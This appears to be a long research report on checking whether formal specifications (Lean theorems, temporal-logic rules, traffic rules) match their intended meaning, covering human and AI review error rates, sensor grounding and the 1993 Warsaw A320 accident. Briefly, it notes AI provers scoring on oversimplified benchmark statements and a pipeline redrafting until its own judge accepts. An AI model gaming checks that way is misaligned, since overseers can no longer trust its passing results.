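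Reviewers also need to know that nobody has changed the statement since they approved it. A target file, or challenge file, contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Once reviewers have approved this file, a program called Comparator can check whether a submitted proof establishes the same statement without extra axioms, even if the proof is millions of lines long and comes from an AI system or a stranger. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) called for target files for many open problems, but pointed out that Comparator needs a trusted party to write the statement.

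OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows the benefit of using a statement written independently of the proof. According to Firsching and colleagues, its main statement came from Formal Conjectures, with changes only to imports, labels and notation. The person who wrote that statement did not know what OpenAI's proof would look like, so they could not have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

Less famous theorems rarely have such a target. In the thread Rute started, Timothy Chow wrote that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even with a cooperative author. Rute later said he worried more about these "little theorems" than about famous problems, where experts would quickly examine any claimed solution.

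### Knowing Lean and knowing the subject

A target file can itself be wrong. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman (2026) asked the Lean community's chat in January about a supposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The replies soon turned to a public Lean version of the problem that the solution was meant to use. That version stated that either every case has a smooth solution that lasts forever, or in some case the solution breaks down.

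Both halves were false for reasons unrelated to fluids. The first half failed because the file recorded how long a solution lasts as a real number, but required that number to be infinite for a solution to last forever. No real number is infinite, so no solution could count as lasting forever. The second half failed because the file set a default value for the region where the equations must hold, and its writer had apparently mistaken that default for a fixed value. A user could replace the region with the empty set, where the equations hold vacuously, and then extend any solution past its supposed breakdown.

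Tomas Skrivan spotted these flaws, and within four hours of his first message about the file, Mirek Olšák had posted Lean code that exploited them to settle the whole statement. Olšák said he knew little about this area of mathematics, and the two had not yet examined its harder parts. Their skill with Lean was enough to show that the formal statement was broken. A reviewer would also need to know the equations to confirm that a repaired version matches the official problem.

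Firsching and colleagues classify mistakes in a way that helps show who can fix them. In a translation mistake, the source text is clear but the formula does not match it. In an underspecified case, the text is accurate but omits a detail that the formula needs. In a source mistake, the text itself differs from what its author intended. They consider translation mistakes the easiest for a Lean expert without subject knowledge to fix, and source mistakes the hardest. At least 83% of the 291 mistakes they had fixed were translation mistakes, though these may also be the easiest to notice.

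Erdős's problem 978 was underspecified. For a polynomial f of degree k, it asked whether infinitely many values f(n) are divisible by no prime raised to the power k − 2. If one such prime power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Several attempts to formalize the problem led its maintainers to add a condition excluding this case, along with two others.

Specialists often leave out what their colleagues already know. Browning and colleagues found that some papers did not specify which kind of "Fourier transform" or "solution" of an equation was intended, although the choice changes the theorem. When the team could not work out the intended meaning, they asked the paper's authors, and they thank twelve mathematicians for answering questions. Even people who know both Lean and the subject may need to ask the authors what they meant.

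### Mistakes that survived careful review

Browning and colleagues chose 50 of the 207 papers and wrote the papers' main theorems in Lean by hand over ten months. They chose mainly theorems that were easy to state, and Mathlib already had all the definitions for 36 of them. Team members then reviewed every statement in depth for missing assumptions, wrong edge cases and misreadings of the paper.

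The team then had AI models audit each file three times, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6, then Claude Fable 5 again. The models had both the paper and the Lean code. In the prompt, the team suggested testing special cases and looking for a short proof or disproof, since a short proof of a hard theorem usually means the statement is wrong. People then reviewed the findings.

The audits found no significant problem in 32 of the 50 statements. In 11 they found mistakes the team had made, and in the other seven they found that the published theorem was false as written because the paper had omitted an assumption. One of these theorems gives a probability an upper limit with the factor log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number, but omits the condition that ℓ is at least 2. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, so the upper limit is 0 even though the probability is positive.

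A mathematician reading that paper would hardly notice that the condition is missing, because the theorem is obviously not about ℓ = 1. But a formal statement covers every case it does not exclude, so a reviewer who reads for the main idea can understand the theorem well and still miss an error in its formalization.

The 11 mistakes mean that 22% of the statements were still mistranslated after review by people who knew Lean and had plenty of time. The reviewers had presumably caught other mistakes earlier, so the share they missed is unknown. The result is still discouraging, because most of the 50 theorems were among the easiest to state. The team fixed the problems before publishing the statements, and nobody had found another mistranslation by October 2026. By then outsiders had proved 40 of the statements in Lean. Those 40 cannot be false, so the main remaining risk is that some of them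 are too weak.

To show how common such mistakes are, Browning and colleagues also cite Formal Conjectures, which had merged 511 fixes for 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026. The ratio of 14% is not an error rate, because the fixes had accumulated since the library began and so include mistakes no longer in it but omit those nobody has found. One statement can also need several fixes, and one fix can correct several statements. Counting methods differ too. Firsching and colleagues report 291 fixed mistakes and include test lemmas in their count of 7,559 statements, which would give less than 4%.

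In a more informative audit of a fixed sample, Firsching and colleagues checked 100 statements from the library, using past fixes, human review and language models, and found 14 unfaithful. The match with the 14% above is a coincidence. Of the 14 statements, seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three claimed less than intended. The library requires someone who knows Lean and the subject to review every contribution, so these mistakes had got past at least one such reviewer. The researchers treat 14% as a minimum. The sample included 43 test lemmas and other basic facts, so the rate for research-level statements may well be higher.

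Mistakes can also go unnoticed through years of use. The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, each written in English and in a formal language such as Lean, and many researchers have used it to compare AI provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the English and Lean versions differed for more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been impossible to prove.

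Many Lean statements included the answer that a contestant would have to find. This makes a problem easier, but it may have been deliberate rather than a slip. Other statements omitted part of the problem or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. One combination of translator and prover solved 77.5% of the test problems when every proof counted, but only 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems were excluded. Researchers pay little attention to statements that are too easy, though they have an incentive to investigate ones that no system can prove.

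### How well people read temporal logic

Engineers usually write rules for machines in temporal logic rather than Lean. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how well people understand temporal logic after a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing the logic, and nobody noticed, including the speaker and the audience members who already knew the logic.

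The survey participants were three groups of students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used temporal logic. Tasks in the later rounds included describing a formula in English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula. The formulas were short and were about either a panel of three lights or a train's engine, door and headlight.

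| Group | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, second round | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers | 15% | 28% |
| Students, fourth round | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always", which at least one person did on every question in every round. When reading formulas, some people assumed an "always" that wasn't there, so they described a formula as applying at every moment when it applied only at the start. Half of the students in the second round, nine of the eleven in the fourth, and two of the researchers forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually.

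A reviewer mostly reads formulas that somebody else wrote, which is easier than writing them. Even so, the researchers misdescribed about one short formula in seven. Specialists did no better in a later survey. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports that people at a 2023 symposium on temporal logic in AI, and some of those people's colleagues, made mistakes in 20% of their answers when describing formulas and 34% when writing them. The questions also covered a version of the logic for traces that end, so the two surveys are not directly comparable.

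A reviewer has to read a formula correctly and also work out whether it allows anything unacceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case had a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team, written in signal temporal logic. Participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

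Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who always answered that they did would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized rules that guaranteed a win, but more often than not they also approved rules that were too weak to prevent a loss.

Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or a decision tree, depending on the case. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

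Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried making people work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten sets of rules in a similar game, this time choosing only between "valid" and "invalid". One group just answered. The others had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They needed three paths that followed the rules and won to answer "valid", or one that followed the rules and lost to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked whether each path followed the rules.

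Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40, but had no clear effect on accuracy. The group that answered without drawing was right 62% of the time, compared with 66% and 67% for the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drawing may not have helped because three winning paths do not show that every path wins. A reviewer has to search for a path that follows the rules and loses, which one participant did by imagining a robot that wanted to be caught.

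Neither experiment gives an error rate for professional review. Most participants were new to the logic and had a single session with an unfamiliar game, and a wrong answer cost them at most a couple of dollars. An engineer reviewing a real system would know it better than the participants knew the game and would have more at stake, but would also face longer specifications and goals that are harder to define than winning a game. The tendency to approve seems more likely to apply to professionals too. Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalyzed the trace questions from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had all studied temporal logic.

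Longer training may work better. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that tracks each user's mistakes and generates more questions about them. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, most often by assuming an "always" that was not there. Each question concerns a single formula, so a person could master them and still be too ready to approve a long specification. The same group has since tried avoiding formulas altogether in *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), asking people with almost no knowledge of the logic to classify traces instead.

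### What people add to AI auditors

One argument for expert review is that the author knows what they meant, and other experts partly know it. A colleague in the same field knows many of its unwritten conventions and can ask the author about the rest. AI models have learned many of these conventions too, which is presumably how they recognized the seven omitted assumptions in the Annals papers. This knowledge helps less with a new safety rule, because its author may have written down nothing except the rule. An expert who has never talked to the author has the same problem.

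Another argument is that people and AI auditors miss different things, so using both is better than using either alone. The Annals audit strongly supports the claim that models catch problems people miss, since they found problems in 18 statements that people had already reviewed. It cannot show whether people catch problems that models miss, because nobody ran the audit on unreviewed statements and then asked people to check for what the models had missed.

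In other studies, people did catch errors that models missed, but the automated checks were weaker. An automated judge marked about 97% of one translator's output as correct, but Ospanov and colleagues reviewed that output and accepted only about 66%. That judge compared back-translations with the source text, whereas the Annals auditors were newer models that could test the Lean code. An expert also rejected a few of the textbook translations that GPT-5.2 and Gemini had both approved. But most of the human reviewers accepted the faulty theorem about infinite series, as both models had.

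The experiments also suggest giving reviewers a different task. Asking them "Is this formula right?" encourages them to approve it. It is probably better to ask for a case that the formula allows but the author would reject, and to have a solver generate candidates. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people such borderline cases automatically, and wonder whether lawyers and auditors, whose jobs involve looking for loopholes, would do better than logicians.

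### Which expert could catch which crossing fault

Suppose two people review the crossing rule. One knows temporal logic but not traffic, and the other knows traffic safety but reads only an English version of the formula. The table gives a prediction for each reviewer.

| Fault | Expert in temporal logic | Expert in traffic safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay stopped" is missing | Should notice that part of the sentence has no counterpart | Should notice, if the English version is accurate |
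| "Always" is missing | Knows what its absence means, but may read it in out of habit | Will notice only if the English version says "at the start" |
| An impossible condition | Will see a condition that the sentence lacks, but may have to ask what values v can take | Knows that speed is never negative |
| The duty lapses early | Can find the case in which the vehicle never brakes | Can say whether that case is acceptable |
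| The detector misses wheelchair users | Cannot see it in the formula | Cannot see it in the formula, but may ask how the vehicle detects people |

The logic expert is the most likely to catch the missing "always", but the surveys suggest that this is less likely than most experts would expect. A reviewer who has just read the English sentence is especially likely to assume the operator is there, since the rule makes little sense without it. Running the formula on a trace that starts with an empty crossing would be safer than relying on careful reading.

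Neither expert is likely to resolve the early lapse alone. The logician can find the case but cannot tell whether the author wanted to allow it. The traffic expert would probably object to a vehicle that never brakes, but may never learn that the formula allows it, because the formula's English version can be as ambiguous as the original sentence. They would have to discuss the case and, if they disagree, ask the author.

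To find the faulty detector, someone has to ask what makes p true on a real street and test the answer with a person in a wheelchair.

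## Whether the terms of a physical safety rule match the things they name

On a real street, p becomes true when software classifies something in camera or radar data as a pedestrian on the crossing. The formula therefore describes how the vehicle responds to a classification, but the rule is meant to protect people. Every basic term in a physical rule has this problem. "Stopped" may stand for a reading from the wheels, "on the ground" for a switch in the landing gear, and "harm" for whatever someone chose to measure. If one of these readings is wrong, a rule with all the right operators can still fail to protect anyone.

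### The world, the machine and the assumptions that link them

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in software requirements, worked out a way to describe this problem in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood the basic issues better. As Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements*, a requirement concerns the world that a machine is supposed to affect. A specification concerns only what the machine shares with that world, such as sensor readings and motor commands. Someone therefore also has to state the facts about the world that connect the two. For the crossing rule:

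```
requirement:    whenever a person is on the crossing, the vehicle comes to rest
                within 3 s and stays at rest until nobody is on the crossing
assumptions:    p is true exactly when a person is on the crossing
                s is true exactly when the vehicle is at rest
specification:  always (p → eventually within 3 s (s and (s weak-until not p)))
```

The requirement must follow from the specification and the assumptions together. Jackson writes this as E, S ⊢ R, where E is the assumptions about the environment, S is the specification and R is the requirement. If an assumption is false, the deduction is still valid, but its conclusion may be false. Strictly, Jackson lets a specification constrain only what the machine controls. Here that would be the brake command, and we would also have to assume that the command results in a stationary vehicle.

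Jackson's main example is a lift. The software cannot observe the car's position, but a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that stops the motor as soon as the sensor switches on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car rise 10 inches instead of 8, it will stop 1.75 inches above the floor, leaving a step for passengers, even though the software still meets its specification.

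Jackson and Zave also ask engineers to write a "designation" for each basic term, an informal rule for recognizing the thing it names. "Mother" could include stepmothers, so Jackson writes "x is the genetic mother of y". A designation for p would have to settle whether "pedestrian" includes a wheelchair user, a child on a scooter and a person with one foot on the curb. Jackson recommends building only on terms that people can recognize reliably. "Harm" is therefore a poor choice, because observers will disagree about whether a bruise, a fright or an injury that appears a week later counts. An engineer would do better to define it by what instruments can measure, such as contact force, and then ask what that definition leaves out.

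Even when a term has a good designation, the sensor may measure something other than what the term names. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson lists this as a contributing cause of the accident.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

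On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. The Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing a pilot and a passenger.

After landing, an aircraft of this type slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels that destroy the wings' lift. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, notes that reverse thrust in flight would be catastrophic. The A320 therefore kept the reversers and spoilers locked until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground. Once the crew had selected them, these conditions applied:

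```
spoilers extend    ↔  both main landing-gear struts are compressed, or
                      the wheels on both main gears turn faster than 72 knots
reversers deploy   ↔  both main landing-gear struts are compressed
```

A strut is the shock absorber in a landing-gear leg, and a load of at least 6,300 kg was necessary to compress one. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which depended on how fast the wheels were turning. The landing then went as follows:

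1. Because of warnings about sudden changes in the wind, the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, although the wind had largely become a tailwind.
2. The right main gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and its strut compressed.
3. Four seconds later, the pilot selected full reverse thrust. The high speed and the bank were still keeping weight off the left gear, so neither the reversers nor the spoilers moved. The crew had no way to override the lock.
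4. Nine seconds after the first contact, the left strut compressed, 1,525 m along the runway. The spoilers were fully out two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power after another three. The wheel brakes took about four seconds to start working.
5. The tires slid on a film of water near the end of the runway, and the aircraft left it at 72 knots.

After the left strut compressed, the aircraft slowed by an average of 1.9 m/s² until the end of the runway. At that rate, it would have needed just under 2,000 m to stop from first contact, when 2,030 m of runway remained. This estimate is rough because brakes work less well while the wings still carry some of the weight, but without the nine-second delay the aircraft might well have stopped on the runway. The investigators nevertheless gave the cause as the crew's decisions, including the decision to continue the landing, and treated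 the braking logic as a contributing factor.

Software engineers often tell a simpler version. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the designers may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That assumption fails during aquaplaning, when a tire rides up on water it cannot squeeze away and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, partly or completely loses contact with the runway. Water probably delayed the wheel brakes, and it certainly weakened them later. But the reversers did not depend on whether the wheels were turning. They stayed locked because the left strut did not compress.

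The key assumption was that both struts are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. This combines two claims that protect against different dangers. The first is that the aircraft is on the ground whenever both struts are compressed. If this is true, the reversers cannot deploy in flight, and it was true at Warsaw. The second, that both struts are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground, was false for nine seconds.

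Suppose engineers had used today's methods to check a sentence such as "The reversers deploy, when selected, if and only if both main-gear struts are compressed." A judge would have approved the formula above, an accurate back-translation would have repeated the sentence, and independent translations would have agreed. Tests of every combination of strut values would have passed. A proof that the software met its specification would also have succeeded, since according to the textbook the software worked as specified.

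The author would probably have approved it too. If somebody had asked whether the reversers should stay locked with one strut compressed and the other extended, the author could sensibly have said yes, since the aircraft might be bouncing back into the air. The question does not mention the speed, the rain or how much runway is left. An expert in landings might have raised those points, but only by thinking about an aircraft instead of comparing the sentence with the formula.

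### Why checks that share the term p miss the fault

Suppose a vehicle drives through two crossings, one empty and one with a wheelchair user whom the detector misses. Its records of the two drives are identical, with p and s false throughout. The rule's author would accept the first drive and reject the second. But a check that uses only the sentence, the formula and the recorded values of p and s has the same information about both drives, so it must treat them alike, however capable the model is.

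Judges, back-translations and comparisons of independent translations all miss the faulty detector because they take the meaning of p as given. A proof about the vehicle's control software also misses it, because the proof takes p as an input regardless of where p came from.

Tests and questions can even create false confidence. Suppose a careful tester adds a case in which a wheelchair user crosses and the vehicle fails to brake. When writing this as a trace, the tester will naturally set p to "yes", because a person is on the crossing. The formula rejects the trace, so the test passes. If asked about the same case in words, the author will say that the vehicle must stop, which also agrees with the formula. The project now has a record of testing the rule for wheelchair users, although on the street the detector would have set p to "no".

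Expert reviewers can make the same mistake. Jackson observes that readers who have no designation for a term infer its meaning from the statements that use it. When a statement seems false, they reinterpret the term instead of challenging the statement. An expert who reads that the vehicle always stops for p will therefore tend to assume that p covers everyone it should.

If the person and the signal have separate symbols, an engineer can use a solver to try to prove the requirement from the specification without assuming anything about the detector. The solver will return a case in which a person is on the crossing and p is false. This does not show that the real detector has such a fault, but it identifies the assumption that somebody has to test outside the formula.

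### What studies of traffic and vehicle rules have checked

Most studies of AI translation in this area compare text with text. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* reports that TR2MTL, a 2024 system, used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.9% accuracy. The later round trips on Texas traffic law also compared only text with text.

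In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a logic programming language. With 19 worked examples in the prompt, the model got 12 right. With instructions to work in four stages and no examples, it got 15 right. The two methods had different outcomes on only five rules, so the gap could be due to chance. People marked the translations against the text of the rules.

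One of the four stages asks the model to describe the road scene that a rule presupposes. Zin and colleagues argue that this grounds each rule in an accurate understanding of the physical environment. It may well help the model identify unstated conditions, but the same model wrote the description, and nobody compared it with a real road. They acknowledge that the model often wrote terms such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without specifying what distance is safe.

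Filling in that term means making claims about the world. German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a decision-making system for automated vehicles, uses a formula equivalent to:

```
safe distance = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + v·t
```

Here v is the following vehicle's speed, a is the hardest it can brake and t is its reaction time, while u and b are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 100 km/h, both can brake at 8 m/s² and the reaction time is half a second, the safe distance is 14 m. If worn tires reduce the following vehicle's braking to 5 m/s², it needs 43 m. A proof that still assumes 8 m/s² would count a 14 m gap as safe, although that is less than a third of the distance needed.

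In *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-generated Outputs for Requirement Verification* (2025), Gupte and Ramesh of General Motors used a small model to translate a handful of seatbelt requirements into Lean and try to prove pairs of them equivalent. They first had to declare by hand which variables in the two versions meant the same thing, and this step took the most time. In one case the model translated "the vehicle is in motion" as a true-or-false variable on one attempt and as a number on the next. The right choice depends on what the car measures, for example whether its speed is above zero or whether it is out of park.

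Gupte and Ramesh's successful example shows how much can go wrong at this step. One requirement is that a chime sound if the average speed is at least some threshold or the seatbelt is inactive. The other has "greater than" instead of "at least". Gupte and Ramesh report a Lean proof that the two are equivalent, but as written they differ when the speed exactly equals the threshold and the belt is fastened. Presumably whoever matched the terms by hand treated the two comparisons as the same. Both requirements also use "or", so the chime would sound in any fast car even if the belt is fastened. That can hardly be what anyone wants, but comparing the requirements could not reveal the problem because both have it.

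*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) describes a more automated process, in which one model writes traffic regulations as a logic program and another, the judge, checks whether the program matches the description. This check also covers only the text. The process shares the weakness seen earlier in Sage, because it keeps producing drafts until its own judge and the compiler both accept one.

### Comparing terms with recorded scenes

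Testing a detector requires a separate record of what was on the street. People can make one by watching recordings of drives, without seeing the value of p, and marking when somebody was on the crossing. An engineer can then count how often p was false when somebody was there and how often it was true when nobody was.

The sample used to test a pedestrian detector has to include the people it might miss. If one crossing in 200 involves a wheelchair user, a random sample of 200 crossings will contain none about 37% of the time. A detector could also miss every wheelchair user and still have excellent average accuracy across all pedestrians. Collecting wheelchair crossings deliberately is better. If the detector recognizes the wheelchair user in all of 300 representative crossings, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate for wheelchair users is below 1%.

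*Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) defined formal terms for relations such as "follows" and "yields to" using measured positions, speeds and maps, then compared the results with labels that people had assigned to 200 scenarios from each of two public driving datasets. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.94 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other.

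This is good evidence that the definitions fit how people use the words. It doesn't test detectors, because the positions came from the datasets' annotations rather than a vehicle's live perception. If an annotator had marked a wheelchair user correctly, the relation would be right even if a vehicle's detector would have missed that person.

A term can also fit its label and still be wrong for a particular rule. Chouai and colleagues define "crosses in front of" by extending a line 10 m ahead of each road user and checking whether the lines meet. This is a reasonable way to describe a scene, but if the crossing rule used it as its condition, the vehicle would often start braking too late. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 10 m in 0.7 seconds and needs about 19 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s².

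In *Commit2Drive* (2026), a driving system built on a language model works from short sentences about the scene, such as one about a stationary car 12 m ahead. During training, these sentences come from the annotated positions of objects. On the road, they come from the model's own detections that score above 0.3. A rule that works when the sentences are based on annotations may therefore fail when the same sentences are based on detections.

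*Commit2Drive* compared its rules with scenes. A separate vision model reviewed 300 combinations of a scene and a driving decision, using images from six cameras and a list of ground-truth facts from the simulator, without access to which decisions the rules allowed. The first version of the rules forbade only accelerating at a red light, so a car could drive through at a constant speed. Two of the final three traffic rules came out of the review. People then checked a random sample of the records. The review found rules that were too weak, but because it used facts from the simulator, it did not test whether the detector would register the light.

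*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) takes another approach to British traffic rules. People analyzed the Highway Code to choose the necessary terms, and a model decides which of them are true in each scene. The model's instructions include consistency requirements, for instance that a road surface can have only one label. This requirement rules out labeling a road both wet and dry, but it does not catch a wet road that the model consistently labels dry.

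### Searching for unacceptable drives that obey the rule

Recordings contain few accidents, so engineers also use simulators to look for them. The simulator has to track the pedestrian's actual position separately from the position given by the vehicle's sensors. An engineer can then search for a drive in which the formula holds for p and s but the vehicle hits someone.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an early version of such a search at a pedestrian crossing. They looked for any collision, without checking whether the car was obeying a formal rule. The car started 35 m away at 42 km/h while a pedestrian walked toward its lane. Their program could alter the pedestrian's acceleration and add errors to the position and speed that the car perceived. It evolved short temporal-logic descriptions of these disturbances, keeping the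 ones that led to likely collisions.

Every trial using the best descriptions ended in a collision, compared with 13% of trials using the researchers' baseline method when sensor errors were small and 8% when they were large. With large errors, the best description combined a particular walking pattern with a constant error in the pedestrian's perceived speed, which made the car misjudge where the pedestrian was. An engineer can read such a description and see what to fix.

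But the search could find only faults that the simulator included. The simulated sensors detected every pedestrian but reported slightly wrong positions, so the wheelchair fault would not have appeared. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads traffic laws, including crosswalk rules, and extracts the road users and conditions for simulated violations. That could produce more varied scenes, but the word "pedestrian" in a law will not by itself add a wheelchair to the scene.

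Such a search could also find problems with the crossing rule even when the detector is perfect. Suppose somebody steps out 10 m ahead of a vehicle going 50 km/h. The vehicle immediately brakes at 5 m/s², hits the person at about 35 km/h and comes to rest 2.8 seconds after they stepped out. This satisfies the formula, which limits how long the vehicle takes to stop but not where it stops. The translation is still faithful if the author meant to limit only the stopping time, but an author who sees the simulated collision will probably want to add a condition on distance or speed.

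Engineers need help from people who know the equipment and the street to decide which faults to simulate. Van Lamsweerde describes a systematic way to question them, which is to suppose that an assumption is false and look for circumstances that would make it so. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to move off. Engines also speed up when the air conditioner starts, so on a hot day the handbrake could release in a parked car.

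Checking p means looking for ways a person could be on the crossing while p is false. A traffic engineer might mention wheelchairs, people who have fallen, a child behind a parked van, and low sun. For s, which may come from wheel speeds, a brake engineer might point out that locked wheels read zero while the vehicle slides on ice. A language model could suggest more cases. These suggestions don't establish how often the real detector fails in such cases, but the engineer can use them to decide which recordings to collect.

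Reports from vehicles in use can reveal failures that nobody imagined. Investigators can examine the scene, the wreckage and witness accounts as well as the recorded values, which is how those at Warsaw could compare whether the aircraft was "on the ground" with what the struts registered. Near misses are a better source because nobody has to get hurt first. A vehicle can log every case in which p becomes true only after the person is well onto the crossing, and people can then review the video. If the detector misses a person entirely, the log will have no such entry, so engineers also need complaints from the public and random samples of video.

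### Whether a vehicle can obey the rule

Even if every term in a rule matches what it names, the rule may require more than the machine can do. Jackson says engineers must show that some machine could satisfy a requirement, given the facts about its environment. For the crossing rule, they would compare the three-second limit with how quickly vehicles stop.

A vehicle braking at a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop from speed v. The table uses 5 m/s² for firm braking and 8 m/s² for an emergency stop on a dry road. Chouai and colleagues base their thresholds on United Nations rules for automated lane keeping. Under those rules, a collision risk is imminent if avoiding the collision would require braking at 5 m/s² or more.

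| Starting speed | Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 5 m/s² | 2.8 s | 19 m |
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 1.7 s | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 5 m/s² | 5.6 s | 77 m |
| 100 km/h | 8 m/s² | 3.5 s | 48 m |

These figures leave out the time needed to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes. If that takes half a second, firm braking from 50 km/h takes 3.3 seconds in total and breaks the rule. To meet the rule from 100 km/h, the vehicle would have to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tires can achieve even on a dry road.

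A faithful formula can therefore be impossible to obey, and none of the checks on its meaning would reveal this. A solver can detect the problem if an engineer adds the vehicle's speed, braking limit and reaction time as assumptions. It can also work out what would make the rule achievable. With firm braking and a half-second delay, a vehicle can stop within three seconds from at most 45 km/h. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the limit is 27 km/h. The vehicle would have to stay within that limit whenever somebody might step onto the crossing. The original sentence does not contain this condition, and its author may find it too strict.

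The vehicle may also lack the information it needs to follow the rule. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The rule is easy to formalize, but no software can implement it with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot tell one passenger from another. "Stay stopped until the crossing is clear" has the same problem if a parked van hides part of the crossing from the vehicle's sensors. Better software cannot solve this, so somebody has to move the van, add a roadside camera, or change the rule so that the vehicle waits until it can see the whole crossing.

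## From one rule to a whole safety specification

Besides a crossing rule, an automated vehicle needs rules about speed, lanes, signals, other vehicles and its own faults, so a full specification could easily contain hundreds of rules. A check that is good enough for one rule may be nearly useless for the whole set, because a single faulty rule can get somebody hurt.

### Two hundred translations

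Suppose 70% of a model's translations are faithful, and a check passes 90% of the faithful ones and 20% of the others. Out of 100 translations, 63 are faithful and pass, and 6 are unfaithful and pass. About 91% of those that pass are therefore faithful (63 of 69). For 200 rules that have all passed, this gives:

```
expected number of unfaithful rules:   200 × 0.087 ≈ 17
chance that all 200 are faithful:      0.913²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 80 million
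```

To have a 90% chance that all 200 are faithful, each needs about a 99.95% chance, or one fault in 2,000 translations.

An engineer could try to show that a translator is this good by asking experts to review a random sample of its accepted translations. If the fault rate were 1 in 2,000, a sample of n translations would contain no faults with probability 0.9995ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches nearly 6,000. If the experts find one fault, they need a total sample of about 9,500 for the same confidence. Reviewing a single project's 200 rules is much less work, so sampling makes sense only for a translator that many projects will use.

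The reviewers would also have to miss very few faults. If they miss half, finding none in a sample of 6,000 shows only that the fault rate is below 1 in 1,000. In the project on theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, 11 of 50 statements were still mistranslated after careful human review, so that kind of review could not establish a rate close to 1 in 2,000.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a fault in one rule doesn't make a fault in another more likely. But one model usually writes all the rules and may repeat a misunderstanding, so faults will tend to occur together. The chance of a set with no faults is then higher than the calculation suggests. For example, suppose that in four projects out of five the model understands the logic well, and each accepted rule is 99.9% likely to be faithful. In the fifth project, each is only 57% likely to be faithful. The average is still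 91%, but now about 65% of projects have no faulty rules. The expected number of faults per project is still 17, because the fifth project has about 86.

Assuming independence causes the opposite error in sampling. Six thousand translations from a few projects may share the same favorable conditions, so a sample with no errors is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

### Rules that affect one another

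A specification may not be faithful even if each rule in it is translated faithfully, because a rule often depends on text elsewhere. Most experiments test sentences separately. The study of Texas statutes, for instance, checked 227 rules one at a time.

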